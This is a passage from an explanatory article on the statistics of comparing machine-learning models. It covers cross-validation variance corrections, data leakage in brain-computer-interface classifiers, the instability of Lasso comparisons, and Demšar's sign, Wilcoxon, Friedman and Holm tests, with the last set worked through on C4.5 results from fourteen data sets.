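The correction is an approximation because ordinary cross-validation does not determine ρ. The true difference, σ² and ρ are all unknown, but the fold differences provide only two statistics, their average and their sample variance s². A small s² could mean that σ² is small, or that σ² is large and the folds are strongly correlated.

Collecting more folds from the same data doesn't solve this. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2004) that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution of the data. According to *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (2016), Nadeau and Bengio proved a similar result for repeated random splits, covering every estimator that is linear or quadratic in the individual losses.

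Nadeau and Bengio designed their correction for random splits, and other researchers later applied it to repeated k-fold cross-validation. It sets the correlation ρ from the size of the test set alone, although the true correlation probably also depends on the algorithm and the data. If the true value in ten repeats of 10-fold cross-validation is 0.2 instead of the assumed 0.1, the corrected test has a false-positive rate of about 18%. If the true value is below 0.1, the test misses more real differences than it would with the correct value. The Bayesian version of the test relies on the same assumption. Newer confidence intervals for cross-validation can also fail.

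When Zeng and colleagues simulated equally good models, the corrected test's false-positive rate was significantly above 5% in 19% of scenarios with five folds and in 44% with ten. The test controlled the rate when they simulated such models in a second way. Its reliability therefore depends on the situation, but it was much better than the ordinary t-test in both sets of simulations.

Zeng and colleagues propose a new test, SHARP (short for "split-half repeated"), that estimates the correlation instead of assuming it:

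1. Split the data at random into two halves.
2. Run k-fold cross-validation separately within each half, and average the differences between the models, which gives one number per half.
3. Repeat with new random halves, for example 60 times with five folds.
4. Estimate σ² and ρ from all these numbers, and use them to calculate the standard error.

The two numbers from the same repeat are independent because the halves share no examples. How far apart they are therefore reveals σ², without any distortion from correlation. Numbers from different repeats do share examples, so comparing them reveals ρ. With J repeats, the variance of the overall average is

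σ² × [1/(2J) + ρ(J − 1)/J]

SHARP kept false positives near or below 5% in nearly all of the 420 scenarios. The 5×2 test also controlled them, but SHARP detected real differences more often, by 27.8 percentage points on average. The corrected t-test came close to SHARP in the first set of simulations and matched it in the second.

These results come from the team that invented SHARP. With five folds, the test trains each model on only 40% of the data. If one model improves faster than the other as it gets more examples, SHARP may favour the model that would perform worse when both are trained on the full data set.

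Zeng and colleagues recommend SHARP as the default for a single data set and the corrected t-test when data are scarce. With two to five data sets, they suggest running one of these tests on each set and checking whether the results agree. With more than five, researchers can apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to one difference per data set, although it has little power with fewer than ten. The Wilcoxon test is valid here because the data sets, unlike folds, are separate samples.

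They also ask authors to report how many values went into the test. Five-fold cross-validation with 100 repeats could produce 500 fold differences or 100 averages, and readers can't judge the p-value without knowing which the test used.

### When the examples are dependent too

Dependence between measurements can make a standard error too small even without cross-validation, as in Williams's mouse videos. The researchers who collected the data had set aside 100 snippets for training, 40 for choosing a model and 60 for testing, instead of using folds. But a mouse hidden behind a tube in one second is usually still hidden in the next, so Williams treated the 20,343 test seconds as only 176 observations, one for each combination of a mouse and a snippet.

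Williams calls this solution conservative. The alternative is to estimate how similar the seconds within a group are. If N examples come in groups of m, and two examples in the same group have correlation r, they carry about as much information as N/[1 + (m − 1)r] independent examples. The mouse data have about 116 seconds per group, so they would be equivalent to about 1,600 independent examples if the correlation were 0.1, and about 350 if it were 0.5. The number would fall to 176 only if the seconds in each group were perfectly correlated.

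Even a sample size of 176 might be too large. Each snippet shows three mice in the same cage, and one mouse can hide another, so the results for the three may be related. Averaging the results within each snippet would leave a sample size of 60.

Randomly assigning individual seconds of this kind of data to folds would also cause leakage, because neighbouring seconds are nearly identical, like the twin molecules in the drug screen. The scores would then be too high, and a larger standard error cannot correct that.

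### Different splits, different winners

*The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* (Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of leakage in passive brain-computer interfaces. These systems estimate a person's mental state from brain signals so that a machine can adapt to it, for example by making a task easier when the user is overloaded.

The researchers used three data sets with 74 participants in total. The participants did "n-back" tasks, in which they watched a series of numbers or letters and had to recognise when one matched the item n steps earlier. A higher n generally means more mental work. Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity, and the classifiers had to use two seconds of the recording to identify whether the participant was doing a harder or easier version of the task.

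Each version of the task ran in blocks of at least 40 seconds. Participants get tired and electrodes shift over time, so recordings from the same block have more in common than the level of mental work. If recordings from one block are in both the training and test sets, a classifier can score well by recognising the block.

Schroeder and colleagues divided each participant's data into three sets, normally recorded at different times, and tried four ways of splitting the data for training and testing. In the strictest, they trained on the first set and tested on the two later ones. In the second, they left out each set in turn for testing. The other two used 10-fold cross-validation that ignored the sets, one with the recordings in order and the other with them shuffled.

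The table shows the four classifiers' average accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The two Riemannian classifiers compare how signals from different electrodes vary together. The band-power classifier uses signal strength at different frequencies, and FBCSP learns which combinations of electrodes best separate the two versions of the task.

| Classifier | Train on first set | Leave one set out | 10-fold, in order | 10-fold, shuffled |
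| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riemannian, broadband | 59.4% | 61.7% | 65.0% | 66.0% |
| Riemannian, narrowband | 65.7% | 67.4% | 72.7% | 74.6% |
| Band power | 62.5% | 65.4% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| FBCSP | 65.9% | 69.8% | 81.8% | 85.2% |

Every classifier scored higher when the split ignored the blocks, but FBCSP gained the most, at 19.3 percentage points. It was almost level with the narrowband Riemannian classifier under the strictest split but led by 10.6 points after shuffling.

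When the two versions of the task were similar in difficulty, the narrowband Riemannian classifier was significantly better than FBCSP under the strictest split but significantly worse in both kinds of 10-fold cross-validation.

Larger training sets explain part of the rise in accuracy, because the four methods trained on different amounts of data. But doubling the data from one training set to two raised FBCSP's accuracy by only 3.9 points, while going from two thirds of the data to nine tenths and also ignoring the blocks raised it by 12 points.

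Schroeder and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by White and Power, who randomly reassigned the labels of half the blocks in recordings of people's emotional states. This did not reduce the accuracy measured by ordinary k-fold cross-validation, which suggests that the classifiers were recognising blocks rather than emotional states. White and Power also argued that keeping blocks together can make accuracy look too low, because a classifier may learn patterns specific to the few blocks it trains on.

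A better significance test would not have shown that the ranking was misleading. Schroeder and colleagues compared the classifiers across participants rather than folds, and FBCSP's lead after shuffling was still highly significant. FBCSP really was better at labelling moments from blocks that had also supplied its training data, but a working interface has to label moments from new blocks.

Keeping the blocks apart is not always enough either. In one data set, participants finished all of a day's runs of one version of the task before starting another version. When the researchers used only the first day, accuracy was on average 10.1 points higher than with all three days, even under the two stricter splits, and FBCSP wrongly appeared to be the best classifier.

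Readers often cannot tell which kind of split produced a published score. In a review that Schroeder and colleagues cite, 93% of studies named their method of cross-validation, but only 25% gave details of how they had divided the data.

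## Two nearly identical regression models whose comparison cross-validation gets wrong

The corrected t-test assumes a value for the correlation between folds. Another approach avoids this assumption by proving when an ordinary standard error is accurate. Such proofs exist for cross-validation on large samples, but they rely on a condition that can fail when two models are very similar. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (Bayle, Janson and Mackey, 2026) shows that this condition fails for two versions of a standard regression method, even on simulated data that suit the method perfectly.

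### Two penalties, 300 and 301

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding up the results. Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the squared errors on the training data. By chance, even useless inputs get coefficients slightly different from zero.

The Lasso discourages this with a penalty on large coefficients. For n training examples, it minimises

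(sum of squared errors)/(2n) + (λ/n) × (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero, which drops those inputs from the model.

Bayle and colleagues simulated data with ten independent inputs. Four had true coefficients of 3, 1, −5 and 3, and the other six had no effect on the outcome. They added normally distributed noise, then compared a Lasso with a penalty of √n to one with a penalty of √n + 1. With n = 90,000 training examples, the two penalties are 300 and 301.

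They used ten-fold cross-validation on data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples and scored the models by squared error. Since they had created the data themselves, they could work out each fitted model's true error and check how often a confidence interval contained the true value.

### Which error the average estimates

To check an interval, we must decide what it should contain. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) gives two targets for a cross-validated average. One is the average true error of the k fitted models, meaning their average error on an unlimited supply of new examples. The other is the learning algorithm's expected error over new training sets of the same size.

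People who plan to use a model may want a third quantity, the error of the final model trained on all the data. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for ordinary least squares with normal noise, cross-validation estimates the average error over new training sets better than it estimates the final model's error. Once the inputs are fixed, the cross-validated score depends only on the residuals (the gaps between the outcomes and the fitted values). The final model's true error depends only on its coefficients, which are independent of the residuals in this setting. An unusually good score therefore doesn't indicate that the final model is unusually accurate.

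Bates and colleagues also tested the usual confidence interval, which treats the errors on individual examples as independent. They simulated 90 examples with 1,000 inputs each and fitted a classifier with a Lasso penalty. The intervals should have missed the true error 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times wider to bring the miss rate down to 10%.

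In *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, Luo and Barber (2024) show that an algorithm's expected error can be very hard to estimate. They consider "black-box" tests, such as cross-validation, which may run the algorithm on any real or simulated data but may not use knowledge of how it works inside. They prove that no such test can reveal much about an algorithm's performance with n training examples unless the researcher has many times n examples in total. The same limit applies to comparing two algorithms. Evaluating one fitted model is easy by comparison, because it only requires enough examples that the model has not seen.

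Luo and Barber also found that it mostly doesn't help to assume that the algorithm is stable, meaning that small changes to the training data have little effect on its predictions. The limit disappears only when the algorithm is so stable that it produces practically the same model from every training set.

Bayle and colleagues chose the easier target, the true errors of the k fitted models. When they compare two algorithms, the target is the average difference in true error between the ten pairs of models that cross-validation produced.

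### When an ordinary standard error works

The central limit theorem is the usual justification for a confidence interval around an average. In its basic form, the average of many independent measurements has a roughly normal distribution around the true mean. Cross-validated scores are not independent, so Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, proved a version for cross-validation. Let N be the number of examples in the whole data set, R̂ the cross-validated average and R the average true error of the k fitted models. Under their condition, the distribution of

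(R̂ − R)/(σ/√N)

approaches a standard normal distribution as N grows. A 95% confidence interval for R is then R̂ ± 1.96σ/√N. The theorem also covers comparisons, with the difference between two models' errors on an example taking the place of a single error.

This interval looks like the ones that produced so many false positives in the biomedical simulations. But Zeng and colleagues asked whether two algorithms were equally good on average, so they counted a lead that came from a lucky training set as a mistake. Here, R includes the effect of chance in the training sets. If model A is better than model B in the ten pairs, the interval should contain that advantage, even if the advantage would disappear with new training data.

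Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no estimator of the variance is unbiased for every distribution. The theorem is also consistent with that proof, because the 2020 estimators of σ² only have to become accurate as the sample grows, and only for algorithms that are stable enough.

To define "stable enough", let h be a model's error on a new example, or the difference between two models' errors. The condition involves two quantities:

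- σ² is the variance of h between test examples, after averaging h over training sets. It is large when some examples are much harder than others or, in a comparison, when the models' relative performance differs a lot between examples.
- γ, the loss stability, measures how much h changes when one training example is replaced. First subtract from h its average over all possible test examples, so that a uniform rise or fall in error doesn't count. Then γ is the expected square of the remaining change.

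Bayle and colleagues combine the two into the relative loss stability:

r = n × γ/σ²

Any of the n training examples could have been different, so n × γ roughly measures their combined influence. The ratio r compares this with the variation between test examples, and the theorem holds if r shrinks to zero as n grows. Each score then depends almost entirely on its own test example, and the test examples are independent. A lower r means a more stable result, despite the ratio's name.

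### Why the difference is less stable than either model

For a single Lasso, σ² hardly changes as the sample grows. Once the model estimates the coefficients well, its remaining errors are almost pure noise, and the variance of the noise does not depend on the sample size. If that variance is τ², σ² approaches 2τ⁴. Meanwhile, γ falls quickly enough for r to approach zero, so the theorem applies.

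Most of the noise cancels when the two Lassos are compared, because they make almost the same error on each example. Their predictions become more alike as n grows, so σ² for the difference shrinks like 1/n². This cancellation is usually the advantage of a paired comparison, but here it also removes nearly all of the variation that was supposed to outweigh the influence of the training data.

What remains is easiest to see in soft-thresholding, a close relative of the Lasso that Bayle and colleagues analysed first. Soft-thresholding takes the ordinary least squares coefficients and moves each one towards zero by λ/n, setting it to zero if it would cross zero. With λ = √n, the threshold λ/n is 1/√n.

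Useful inputs cause no trouble because, in a large sample, their coefficients are far above the threshold. Both versions therefore keep them, and the two versions' coefficients for these inputs always differ by 1/n.

A useless input's least squares coefficient, by contrast, is typically about 1/√n from zero, which is also the size of the threshold. With some training sets, both versions drop the input and so agree exactly, while with others both keep it and their coefficients differ by 1/n.

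Now replace one training example. This moves the least squares coefficient by roughly 1/n, which usually changes nothing. But there is a chance of about 1/√n that the coefficient was close enough to the threshold to cross it, and in that case the gap between the two versions changes by about 1/n. The average squared change is therefore about

1/n² × 1/√n = n^(−2.5)

Multiplying γ by n and dividing by σ², which is about 1/n², gives about √n. This argument is rough, but Bayle and colleagues prove that γ shrinks no faster than n^(−2.5), so r grows at least as fast as √n. They then show that the result also holds for the Lasso, because its coefficients on these data are so close to those from soft-thresholding.

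The table shows how each quantity changes with n. The first two rows come from theorems about soft-thresholding, and the rates in the last two come mainly from simulations.

| What is measured | σ² | γ | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error of one soft-thresholding model | constant | 1/n² | 1/n |
| Difference between two, with some useless inputs | 1/n² | n^(−2.5) or slower | √n or faster |
| Difference between two, with no useless inputs | 1/n² | 1/n⁴ | 1/n |
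| Difference between two ridge regressions | 1/n² | 1/n⁴ | 1/n |

Ridge regression penalises the squares of the coefficients. It shrinks them smoothly without setting any to exactly zero, so no coefficient can cross a threshold. With soft-thresholding, the comparison is also stable when every input is useful, but a single useless input makes it unstable.

Even the unstable comparison looks stable by the usual standard, because γ is tiny and keeps shrinking. It is unstable because σ² shrinks almost as fast. A researcher who checked each Lasso separately would find nothing wrong with either.

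### How often the intervals were right

Bayle and colleagues repeated the cross-validation 50,000 times. With 100,000 examples, the intervals for a single Lasso's error contained the true value about as often as they should at every confidence level, but the intervals for the difference in error between the two Lassos contained the true difference far less often than they should.

These intervals used the true value of σ, so a poor estimate of σ cannot explain the failure. In practice, a researcher would have to estimate σ. For the unstable comparisons, the estimate tended to be too high, which made the intervals wider, but they were still too narrow.

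| | Moderate samples | 100,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error of one model | Accurate | Accurate |
| Difference between two models | Too narrow | Too narrow |

The intervals for the difference also failed when the penalty was not fixed at √n. The researchers chose the Lasso's penalty by a separate cross-validation inside each training set, as many users would, and added 1 to it for the second model. The chosen penalties clustered around a constant multiple of √n.

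The simple setting makes the result more convincing. The inputs were independent, the noise was normal, and the true relationship was linear, so messy data cannot explain the result.

### Does such a small difference matter?

For prediction, the choice between these two Lassos hardly matters. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1, so a good model's squared error is also about 1. The expected errors with penalties of 300 and 301 then differ by about 0.0000002, according to a rough calculation for soft-thresholding with 90,000 training examples. The standard error from the theorem is about 0.00000014. As the sample grows, both shrink at the same rate, so even a much larger data set would not make the difference clear.

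The statistician Aki Vehtari discussed related work on Bayesian models in a 2020 blog post. He and two colleagues had found that when models make very similar predictions, the uncertainty estimates for their comparison can be badly wrong, and that collecting more data does not always fix this. But if the predictions are nearly the same, choosing the wrong model makes little difference to predictive performance. One reader objected that effects in the social sciences are often small. Vehtari replied that cross-validation is still useful for showing that a difference in predictive performance is small, and that it is hard with any method to tell a very small effect from none.

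The misleading intervals matter more when researchers want to claim that one method is better, because an interval that is too narrow can exclude zero and make a trivial or non-existent advantage look established. Researchers could reveal that an advantage is trivial by reporting the size of the difference, or by deciding in advance which differences are too small to matter.

The theorems cover only pairs of Lasso or soft-thresholding models whose penalties differ by a roughly constant amount, with a fixed number of inputs, at least one of which is useless. Bayle and colleagues also leave open whether a comparison that fails the stability condition always produces invalid intervals.

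Comparisons are safer when the two models keep making different predictions however much data they get. The σ² of the difference then normally stays well above zero, and its γ is at most twice the sum of the two models' separate γ values, because (a − b)² is never more than 2a² + 2b². Two models that are stable enough on their own will therefore normally give a stable comparison too. The risk arises when both models approach the same predictions, which can happen with two settings of one algorithm or with two different algorithms that both come close to the best possible predictions.

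Bayle and colleagues recommend checking relative stability before using cross-validation to compare models, but this is hard to do in practice. To estimate σ² and γ in their simulations, they generated new data up to five million times. A researcher with one real data set can't do that, and the paper offers no simple test to use instead.

It does offer a safe but very wide interval. For 95% confidence in the difference, the researcher calculates a 97.5% interval for each model's error. The lowest plausible difference is the bottom of the first interval minus the top of the second, and the highest is the top of the first minus the bottom of the second. If the intervals were 1.98 to 2.02 and 1.97 to 2.01, the interval for the difference would run from −0.03 to 0.05.

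This works whenever the separate intervals do, but it loses the benefit of pairing. In the simulations, the resulting interval was several orders of magnitude wider than the interval from the theorem. In the example with penalties of 300 and 301, it would extend about 0.02 on either side of the estimate, roughly 100,000 times the difference between the models.

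## Four versions of a decision-tree learner averaged over fourteen data sets

Researchers who want to show that a learning algorithm works well in general test it on many data sets and often average the scores. Each data set then counts as one measurement, so if the data sets are independent, overlap between folds no longer makes the standard error of a difference between algorithms too small. But a one-point difference may not mean the same thing on every data set, and a single data set may determine which algorithm has the highest average.

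*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) describes both problems and recommends tests that researchers still use. One of its examples is small enough to rework by hand.

### Four learners and their averages

C4.5 is a learning algorithm that builds decision trees, which classify an example by applying a series of tests to it. The setting m is the minimum number of examples in a leaf, where a series of tests ends. The setting cf controls how heavily the algorithm prunes the tree.

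Demšar compared plain C4.5, with its settings m and cf fixed, to three versions that tuned m, cf or both. Tuning used five-fold cross-validation inside the training data to choose among nine values of m and four of cf, so the version that tuned both chose from 36 combinations. The 14 data sets, each with two classes, came from the public UCI repository. The score is again the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

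| Data set | Plain C4.5 | m tuned (C4.5+m) | cf tuned (C4.5+cf) | Both tuned (C4.5+m+cf) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult (sample) | 0.763 | 0.768 | 0.771 | 0.798 |
| Breast cancer | 0.599 | 0.591 | 0.590 | 0.569 |
| Breast cancer Wisconsin | 0.954 | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.967 |
| Contraceptive choice | 0.628 | 0.661 | 0.654 | 0.657 |
| Ionosphere | 0.882 | 0.888 | 0.886 | 0.898 |
| Iris | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.916 | 0.931 |
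| Liver disorders | 0.661 | 0.668 | 0.609 | 0.685 |
| Lung cancer | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.563 | 0.625 |
| Lymphography | 0.775 | 0.838 | 0.866 | 0.875 |
| Mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Primary tumor | 0.940 | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.962 |
| Rheum | 0.619 | 0.666 | 0.614 | 0.669 |
| Voting | 0.972 | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Wine | 0.957 | 0.978 | 0.946 | 0.970 |
| Average | 0.805 | 0.820 | 0.809 | 0.827 |

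C4.5+m+cf would rank first under the naïve average method. Its average is 0.007 higher than that of C4.5+m, but it beat C4.5+m on only six data sets, lost on five and tied on three.

### One data set can decide the order

C4.5+cf's average score is 0.004 higher than plain C4.5's. On lymphography it scored 0.091 higher, which alone adds 0.0065 to the difference in averages. Without lymphography, plain C4.5's average is higher by 0.003.

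The other data sets give no clear winner. C4.5+cf won on seven of the 14, lost on six and tied on one. The standard error of the average difference is about 0.009, more than twice the lead, so a reader who saw the standard error would not take the lead seriously.

Some comparisons in the table are less fragile. We would have to remove eight data sets before plain C4.5 overtook C4.5+m+cf. For C4.5+cf, the breakdown point (the smallest share of data sets whose removal reverses the order) is one in 14. However, *Position* notes that a low breakdown point can also reflect a diverse benchmark.

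Demšar objects to averages partly because an excellent result on one data set can make up for poor results on most of the others. Demšar argues that in general we probably prefer classifiers that do well on as many problems as possible.

Not everyone shares that preference. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with a 90% chance of losing by a trivial amount and a 10% chance of a major gain. Many people would choose that model, and it would also have the better average. An outlier data set is therefore a reason to consider what the gain is worth rather than to delete the data set.

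### What a point is worth

Adding up differences from several data sets makes sense only if they are commensurable, that is, if a given difference means the same on each data set. Demšar quotes Webb, who wrote in 2000 that "it is debatable whether error rates in different domains are commensurable".

The problem is plainest when the scores have units. Suppose two models predict journey times and parcel weights, with these made-up average errors:

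| Task | A's error | B's error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Journey times, in minutes | 8 | 10 |
| Parcel weights, in kilograms | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 5.5 | 6 |

Model A has the lower average error. If we weigh the parcels in grams, the averages become 1,504 for A and 1,005 for B, so B now has the lower average even though the predictions are the same. The journeys now hardly affect the averages, because their errors are tiny numbers next to the errors in grams.

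AUCs from different data sets are not commensurable, even though AUC has no unit. On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, tuning m raised the AUC from 0.954 to 0.971, which cut the distance from a perfect score by 37%. On the rheum data, it raised the AUC from 0.619 to 0.666, which cut the distance by only 12%. Yet the rheum gain adds almost three times as much to the average. Whether it should count for more depends on what people would do with the two models.

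Demšar goes further and calls the averages meaningless if the results are not comparable. In support, the paper reports that no more than 10% of the relevant papers at a leading machine-learning conference gave averages over data sets in any year from 1999 to 2003. Demšar infers from this that the community found such averages meaningless, but the evidence is weak because researchers may have left them out for other reasons.

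Averaging scores is reasonable when the data sets are related, such as records of the same disease from several hospitals, because a one-point difference probably means much the same in each. Demšar accepts averaging in this case.

The other is a known mix of uses with known values. Suppose a bank assesses 9,000 card payments and 1,000 loans a day, and a mistake costs $1 on a payment and $50 on a loan. Model A gets 2% of payments and 10% of loans wrong, while model B gets 4% and 9% wrong. A has the lower plain average error, at 6% against 6.5%. But A's mistakes cost $5,180 a day and B's cost $4,860, so the bank should choose B. The bank's calculation is also an average, but weighted by how often each task occurs and what a mistake costs.

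Nobody has specified how much each of the 14 UCI data sets matters, so an equal average gives a point on the mushroom data the same weight as a point on the lung cancer data.

### Counting wins and ranking differences

The sign test ignores the size of the differences, so they don't need to be comparable across data sets. If two algorithms are equally good, each should win on about half of the data sets. The researcher counts the wins and calculates how unusual that count would be if the algorithms were equally good.

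C4.5+m beat plain C4.5 on ten data sets, lost on two and tied on two. Demšar gives each algorithm one of the ties, so C4.5+m has 11 wins out of 14. According to the paper's table of critical values, 11 is just enough for significance at the 0.05 level.

That verdict is borderline. The threshold in the table matches a normal approximation, 14/2 + 1.96 × √14/2, or 10.7 wins. The exact two-sided p-value for 11 wins out of 14 is 0.057, which is not significant at the 0.05 level. Leaving out the ties instead gives 10 wins out of 12, with p = 0.039.

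Some researchers count a win on a data set only if the difference there is statistically significant. Demšar argues against this with an extreme case in which algorithm A beats B on all 1,000 data sets, but never significantly. Luck is a poor explanation for that pattern, yet counting only significant wins would ignore all 1,000 results.

The paired t-test uses the size of each difference, so, like the average, it requires differences that are comparable across data sets. When there are few data sets, it also requires the differences to be roughly normally distributed, and tests for normality are unlikely to detect a departure from it in such small samples.

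An outlier can even weaken the t-test's evidence for the model that benefits from it. C4.5+m leads plain C4.5 by 0.016 on average, with t = 2.8, above the 2.16 needed for significance. If C4.5+m had scored 0.988 on lymphography instead of 0.838, its average lead would grow to 0.026, but t would fall to about 1.8, because the outlier increases the standard error faster than the average.

Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test for comparing two algorithms. It works like this:

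1. Subtract one algorithm's score from the other's on each data set.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs. The smallest gets rank 1, and tied differences share the average of their ranks.
3. Add up the ranks of the data sets that each algorithm won, and split the ranks of any zero differences evenly.
4. Compare the smaller sum with a critical value.

Between C4.5+m and plain C4.5, the difference is largest on lymphography, which gets rank 14. Lung cancer and mushrooms, where the difference is zero, get rank 1.5 each. The ranks add up to 93 for C4.5+m and 12 for plain C4.5. With 14 data sets, the difference is significant if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so C4.5+m is significantly better here.

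The imaginary score of 0.988 would not change this result, because the difference on lymphography already has the highest rank. For C4.5+cf against plain C4.5, the rank sums are 48 and 43 after leaving out the single tie, so there is no sign of a real difference.

The Wilcoxon test still requires differences to be somewhat comparable across data sets, because it ranks them by size. A gain of 0.063 on lymphography ranks above a gain of 0.047 on rheum, although how much larger it is doesn't matter. In the example with journeys and parcels, changing kilograms to grams could change which differences rank highest, and therefore the test's result.

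Demšar also compared the tests on real algorithms. He drew 1,000 samples of ten data sets from a collection of 40, giving data sets that favoured one algorithm a higher chance of selection. The Wilcoxon test rejected equality more often than the t-test in almost all cases, and the sign test rejected it least often. This doesn't show which test was right more often, since nobody knew the correct answer for each pair of algorithms. Demšar says the correct answer partly depends on which kind of difference the researcher wants to measure.

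### Comparing all four at once

Demšar recommends the Friedman test for comparing more than two algorithms. The researcher ranks the algorithms on each data set, with 1 for the best, and averages each algorithm's ranks.

| Algorithm | Average rank |
| --- | --- |
| C4.5+m+cf | 1.964 |
| C4.5+m | 2.000 |
| C4.5+cf | 2.893 |
| C4.5 | 3.143 |

If all four were equally good, each average rank would be close to 2.5. For k algorithms with average ranks R₁ to R_k on N data sets, the Friedman statistic is

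χ² = 12N/[k(k + 1)] × [R₁² + … + R_k² − k(k + 1)²/4]

This gives 9.28. Demšar then uses a less conservative version:

F = (N − 1)χ²/[N(k − 1) − χ²]

The result is 3.69, above the critical value of 2.85, so at least some of the algorithms differ. To find out which, the researcher needs a follow-up test. The Nemenyi test counts two algorithms as different if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

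CD = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

q comes from a table and accounts for the number of comparisons. With four algorithms, q is 2.569 at the 0.05 level and the critical difference is 1.25. The largest gap, between plain C4.5 and C4.5+m+cf, is 1.18, so the Nemenyi test finds no significant difference between any pair. The data show that some of the four algorithms differ but not which ones. The critical difference also grows with the number of algorithms and becomes very large in a study of 96 models.

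At the 0.10 level the critical difference falls to 1.12, and both C4.5+m and C4.5+m+cf are significantly better than plain C4.5. C4.5+cf does not differ significantly from any of the others. Demšar warns against saying that it belongs to both the better and the worse group, and concludes only that there are too few data to place it.

These tests need different things from the scores:

| Method | What it uses from each data set | Must differences be commensurable? |
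| --- | --- | --- |
| Average or paired t-test | Size of the difference | Yes |
| Wilcoxon test | Rank of the difference among all the differences | Only their order |
| Sign test | Which algorithm won | No |
| Friedman and Nemenyi tests | Each algorithm's placing | No |

All of them treat the data sets as independent samples from the problems the researcher cares about. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues doubt that this holds for a fixed benchmark, because researchers develop their algorithms on the same data sets they later test them on. They suggest reading the p-value as a description of how strongly two sets of results differ, not as a prediction for new problems.

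### Correcting for many comparisons

Making many comparisons raises the chance of false positives. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Four algorithms form six pairs, so each p-value would have to be below 0.05/6, or about 0.0083, to count as significant.

A researcher who decides in advance to test only whether tuning improves on plain C4.5 makes three comparisons instead of six, so the correction is smaller. The Bonferroni–Dunn test, which applies this correction to average ranks, then requires a gap of just under 1.17. The gap for C4.5+m+cf is large enough at 1.179, but the gap for C4.5+m is slightly too small at 1.143.

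Holm's procedure keeps the same protection against false positives but detects more differences. It starts with the smallest p-value, and makes the threshold less strict after each success:

| Compared with plain C4.5 | p-value | Holm's threshold | Significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4.5+m+cf | 0.016 | 0.05/3 = 0.017 | Yes |
| C4.5+m | 0.019 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | Yes |
| C4.5+cf | 0.607 | 0.05/1 = 0.050 | No |

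If any p-value misses its threshold, Holm's procedure stops and treats all the larger ones as non-significant too.

The same 14 data sets therefore support no pairwise claim at the 0.05 level under the Nemenyi test, one under Bonferroni–Dunn and two under Holm. Any of these results is legitimate only if the researcher chose the question and the procedure before seeing the results. Someone who tried all three procedures and reported the most favourable result would be selecting for luck, much as someone does by picking the model with the highest average score.

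For studies that compare all pairs of classifiers, García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”*, recommend alternatives to the Nemenyi test, which they call very conservative. When they compared five classifiers on 30 data sets, four of the ten pairs differed significantly under the Nemenyi test and five under Holm's procedure.

Shaffer's procedure, which also uses the logical relations between comparisons, found six differences. If algorithms A and B differ, a third algorithm C can be truly equal to at most one of them, so the correction can be smaller. The Bergmann–Hommel procedure takes this reasoning further and found eight differences, but the computation it requires grows quickly with the number of algorithms.

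None of these would find a significant difference between any two of the four C4.5 versions when all pairs are compared by average rank, because the smallest p-value, 0.016, is above the starting threshold of 0.0083.

### Rescaling the scores

Researchers have also tried to make scores commensurable before averaging them. One way is to use relative differences, for example by dividing each difference by the average of the two scores. Another, which Webb used, is the geometric mean of the ratios between the two algorithms' scores:

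(c₁/d₁ × c₂/d₂ × … × c_N/d_N)^(1/N)

where c and d are the two algorithms' scores on each data set. As Demšar points out, this is essentially an ordinary average of differences between logarithms. It removes the problem of units, because changing kilograms to grams multiplies both errors by 1,000 and leaves their ratio unchanged. In the example with journeys and parcels, B would come first in either unit.

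The outlier still affects the geometric mean, however. C4.5+cf is ahead of plain C4.5 by 0.3%, but plain C4.5 is ahead by 0.6% when lymphography is excluded.

The result also depends on which quantities we divide. If we take the ratio of the distances from a perfect AUC instead, C4.5+cf comes out about 7% better, and still about 3.5% better without lymphography. This calculation has to leave out the mushrooms data set, where both distances are zero and the ratio is undefined. Removing lymphography reverses the order in the earlier calculation but not in this one, although both use relative differences.

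*TabArena* (2025), a regularly updated benchmark for tabular data, includes a normalised score, which is 1 for the best method on each data set and 0 for the median method. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) notes that this score, unlike ranks, keeps some information about the size of the differences between methods.

But the normalised score also enlarges small differences. On the voting data, the best of Demšar's four algorithms is 0.006 above the median, and on lymphography the best is 0.023 above. The normalised score would count both gaps as 1. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that the score also depends on which other methods are in the comparison, because they determine the best and the median.

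The same is true of *z*-scores, which *ScoringBench* (2026) uses alongside Demšar's average ranks. A model's *z*-score on a data set is its difference from the average score, divided by the standard deviation across models. Adding one very bad model can increase that standard deviation and shrink the differences between the other models' *z*-scores.

TabArena's "improvability" is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's error. It removes units but treats halving the error as equally valuable on every data set. *TabICLv2* (2026) mainly reports improvability because it is easy to interpret, and notes that rank-based measures are robust to outliers.

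Many reports on TabArena also give Elo ratings, which come from chess. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a 400-point lead corresponds to ten wins for every loss. Like the sign test, Elo doesn't account for the size of each win.

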